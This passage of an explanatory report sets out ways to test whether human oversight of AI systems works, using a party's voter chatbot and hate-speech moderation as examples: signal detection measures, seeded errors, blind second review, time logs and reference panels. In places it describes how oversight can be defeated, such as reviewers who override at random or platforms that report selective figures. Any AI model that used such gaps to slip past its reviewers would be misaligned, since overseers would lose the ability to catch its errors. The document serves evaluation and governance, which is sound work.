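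Empirical tests can show whether human oversight works, but Langer and colleagues point out that they require people with expertise in user studies, that the results may not carry over to other settings, and that reliable conclusions often take several studies. Small businesses may struggle to run such tests. Yet without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it was the best possible.

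They suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems to be the wrong time to test, because the most worrying oversight arrangements clearly pass the checklist but fail in use. It would be better to use the checklist to reject bad arrangements quickly, then test those that pass if their errors could do serious harm.

A basic test could take the party only five working days of staff time, plus preparation. Each of its five overseers would spend a six-hour day on 90 prepared conversations, ten of which contain a serious error. That gives 50 chances to see whether an overseer catches an error. If they catch 35, their catch rate is 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. This is precise enough to tell useful oversight from useless, but not to choose between two similar control panels.

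*On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, a later version of the paper, also raises the question of when to update the tests. The party should repeat its test at least when the language model, the control panel or most of the staff change.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed the definition of effective oversight mentioned earlier, under which an overseer must meet four conditions. The party could test each of them:

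| Condition | What it means | Possible test for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Hold a drill and count the replies that go out after someone presses "stop" |
| Access to knowledge | They know enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Check whether they can find known errors using only the control panel |
| Self-control | They can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Compare their catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift |
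| Fitting intentions | They want to reduce the risk | Compare how often they correct errors that help the party and errors that hurt it |

A stop button that doesn't work gives an overseer no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such options "pseudo-options". A lack of real options may also affect how people see their role. In a drone oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash.

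According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They find the first three conditions reflected in Articles 14(4) and 26(2) of the AI Act. But the law has little direct equivalent for fitting intentions, which is the condition most in doubt for a campaign employee.

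The four conditions deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because this depends on the setting. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by its results, meaning how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The party needs both approaches, so that it can measure whether its oversight works and use the conditions to help explain why if it doesn't.

### Signal detection

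In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using *signal detection theory* to analyse how people detect AI errors. Applied to oversight, the theory separates how well reviewers can spot wrong outputs from how readily they override outputs. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer overrides.

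The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some correct ones look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the basic model, in which the impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. The reviewer overrides every output that looks worse than some cut-off.

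Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

- Sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. If it is zero, the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from sound ones. The criterion is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a high criterion needs strong evidence before overriding.

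Suppose the party's reviewers check 10,000 draft replies on sensitive topics before voters see them, and 200 of the drafts are wrong. The reviewers override 70% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the sound ones, which gives a d' of about 1.81 and a c of about 0.38. As they come to rely more on the chatbot, they can tell wrong drafts from sound ones as well as before, but their criterion, c, rises to 1.0. They now override about 46% of the wrong drafts and about 2.9% of the sound ones.

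| | No review | c = 0.38 | c = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts corrected | 0 | 140 | 92 |
| Wrong drafts that reach voters | 200 | 60 | 108 |
| Sound drafts overridden | 0 | 980 | 280 |
| Drafts handled correctly | 98% | 89.6% | 96.1% |

Corrections fell from 140 to 92 because the reviewers became more reluctant to override, not because they got worse at spotting errors. The manager should therefore look at what made them more reluctant, such as the instructions, the screen or pressure from colleagues. A manager who saw only the fall in corrections might instead send them on a course about spotting errors, which wouldn't address the cause.

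*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift of this kind. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, either alone or with one of four kinds of help from an AI. The three kinds that included a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, so participants needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly. A test of accuracy alone can therefore miss a change in how people decide. The experiment doesn't show how a party's overseers would behave, because it measured how readily people accepted a theme, not how readily they overrode the AI.

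A higher criterion is sometimes better. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best criterion, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 49 sound drafts for every wrong one, the best criterion is 0.38 if missing an error does about 25 times as much harm as overriding a sound draft, and 1.0 if it does about eight times as much. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the best criterion would be about 2.2, and the reviewers would correct only 21 of the 200 errors.

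The model is a simplification. If some errors are blatant and others subtle, the curve for wrong outputs may be wider than the curve for sound outputs. In that case, d' can change even if only the cut-off moves. A test report should therefore include H and F as well as the two derived numbers.

### Why the override rate is not enough

The easiest figure to collect is the share of outputs that reviewers override. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, this rate equals p × H + (1 − p) × F. The formula contains three unknowns, so very different situations can produce the same rate. In each row below, the reviewer overrides 100 of 10,000 outputs:

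| Situation | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Sound outputs overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, attentive reviewer | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Poor system, passive reviewer | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 910 |
| Poor system, reviewer who overrides at random | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 990 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This would expose both reviewers of the poor system, who override 1% of outputs when 10% are wrong. But a reviewer who overrode 10% of outputs at random would pass. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with a close review of individual cases. The same problem makes platforms' reversal rates hard to interpret.

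### Seeded errors

An organisation can measure the hit rate directly by mixing outputs it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work. The party could add invented conversations to the alert queue, such as one in which the chatbot names a polling station that has closed. The software must reveal that the conversation is invented before the overseer's response takes effect, or an overseer who responds correctly might stop the chatbot for real voters. A separate copy of the control panel, as suggested for AESIA's forced error mode, avoids that danger, but overseers then know they are being tested and may try harder.

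Seeded errors should be rare. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a queue full of seeded ones would overstate the reviewers' catch rate. With four seeded errors a day among 400 real alerts, the party needs 25 days to collect 100 results. A catch rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

With only ten seeded errors, an overseer might catch them all, which gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and divides by the number of errors plus one, so ten out of ten counts as about 95%.

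*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may also find omissions hard to spot, so the party should include some in its test, such as a reply that gives the right voting date but leaves out the need to bring identification. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. The party can check for false alarms by adding conversations it has reviewed and found sound, and can make the errors more realistic by reusing mistakes its chatbot has made.

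Reviewers also need the same amount of time in the test as at work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32% of seeded defects when it could look up one fact, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine. If reviewers get four minutes per conversation at work, a test that gives them ten is weak evidence of how well they do the job.

Placing errors in the queue tests only the overseers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how many seeded flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. If the chatbot's alert software flags 80% of serious errors and the overseers catch 70% of those, together they catch only 56%.

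### Blind second review

Seeded errors test only how reviewers handle mistakes that someone anticipated. To find unanticipated mistakes, a second reviewer can judge a random sample of real outputs without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the software's risk rating. A third person can then examine the cases where the two disagree.

The sample must include outputs that the first reviewer approved, because those include the errors the reviewer missed. It must also be large. In the example with a criterion of 1.0, the reviewers approve 9,628 drafts, of which 108 are wrong, so a sample of 1,000 approved drafts would contain only about 11 wrong ones.

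Researchers often summarise agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two reviewers each label 20% of posts as hate speech. They would agree on 68% of posts by chance, so if they agree on 84%, kappa is only 0.5. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts independently assessed 280 runs of AI-assisted research without knowing which set-up had produced each one, and reached an average kappa of 0.67. A high kappa doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

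### Comparison with no review

Reviewers can add mistakes as well as remove them, so a good catch rate does not prove that the review is worth having. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of a research seminar, proposes comparing a system's performance with and without oversight, among other measures. The party can make this comparison by logging both the chatbot's draft and the final reply and scoring them against the same reference answers.

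In the example, review with a criterion of 0.38 prevents 140 errors and blocks 980 sound drafts. It does more good than harm only if a missed error is at least seven times as harmful as a wrong override. With a criterion of 1.0, a missed error need only be about three times as harmful. In both cases, simple accuracy would be higher with no review, but accuracy is misleading when errors are rare.

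Records can't show every effect of oversight. For example, a provider may test its chatbot less carefully because it expects overseers to catch the mistakes. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for compulsory randomised controlled trials of oversight as part of the conformity assessment, but the final Act doesn't require them. The piece also argued against using a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent the system's biases.

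Any comparison should involve real work as far as possible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much existing research for relying on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

### Logs of review time

Time logs are easy to collect, and using them doesn't require anyone to decide which outputs were wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the median review time with the time available and tracking the length of the queue. But the median can hide many very short reviews. If 45% of reviews last five seconds and the rest last four minutes, the median is four minutes. The party should look at the whole distribution, especially the shortest reviews of the most difficult cases.

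Very short review times can expose a nominal review, but long ones don't prove that a review was careful, because an overseer may leave an alert open while doing something else. Even real extra effort doesn't always improve accuracy. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

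A more informative log would record the reviewer's judgement before the machine's recommendation appears, and then the final decision. Comparing the two would show how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation and, with seeded errors, how often the change was for the worse.

### When people disagree about the right answer

To calculate a hit rate, someone must first decide which outputs are wrong, and people often disagree about satire, hate speech or a chatbot's summary of a rival's tax plan.

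Suppose a filter removes 1,000 posts as hate speech, and a panel of five people examines them. The panel unanimously considers 60 removals wrong and 800 right, and it splits on the other 140. A platform's reviewer, working separately, restored 50 of the 60, 40 of the 800 and 70 of the 140. The reviewer's results depend on how the test treats the split cases:

| Treatment of the 140 split posts | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Criterion |
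|---|---|---|---|
| Count the removals as right | 83% | 12% | 0.11 |
| Count the removals as wrong | 60% | 5% | 0.70 |
| Leave them out | 83% | 5% | 0.34 |

The reviewer made the same decisions in all three rows. A platform that wanted a good result could leave out the split posts and report the best figure in each column, even though human judgement matters most on those posts.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker recognise this problem for fairness, where a tester must choose a standard before measuring how well people detect violations. Laux and Ruschemeier go further for legal questions, arguing that these have no correct answer outside the legal procedure. On that view, a panel can predict whether a court would find a post illegal, but its answer is only a proxy for a judgment.

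An agreed reference panel is still better than letting whoever runs the test decide the right answers. Its members should know the language and the political context, and should include people with legal training, people from groups targeted by hate speech, and people with different political views. They should vote separately before discussing a case, and the test report should include how often they disagreed. It also matters who appoints them, because a panel chosen by the party would probably share its view of the rival's tax plan, and one chosen by the government could treat official opinion as the right answer.

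When the panel splits on a case, the test can check whether the reviewer read the whole post, identified the relevant rule, considered whether the post was satire and chose the mildest measure that would work. A reviewer who did all this may deserve a good mark whichever way they decided.

Some tests don't require agreement on the correct decision. The party could prepare two versions of a doubtful claim about a tax plan that differ only in which party they attack, and randomly show each overseer one version. If overseers block the claim 60% of the time when it attacks their own party but 30% of the time when it attacks the rival, they are applying a double standard. An overseer who blocks everything would pass this test, so passing it is not enough to show that oversight works.

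### Reporting each kind of error separately

Reviewers can harm rights by wrongly upholding a removal, which restricts the author's speech and keeps the post from readers, or by wrongly restoring a post, which may expose the people it targets to abuse or threats.

A useful report would therefore give both error rates, and the number of cases behind them, for each language and type of content. For political speech, it should also separate the cases by which side benefits from the mistake. A false alarm rate of 1% for posts that support the government and 9% for posts that criticise it would be unacceptable, even if the overall rate of 5% looked acceptable.

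The party could also set a different criterion for each type of reply. Overseers should readily block doubtful replies about voting deadlines, where a mistake can cause someone to lose their vote, but should need much stronger evidence before blocking a political argument. How much stronger depends on the relative harm of wrongly blocking a reply and wrongly allowing one. According to Langer and colleagues' seminar report, any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. The party should write down its choice before the test, so that it can't pick the threshold that its overseers happen to meet.
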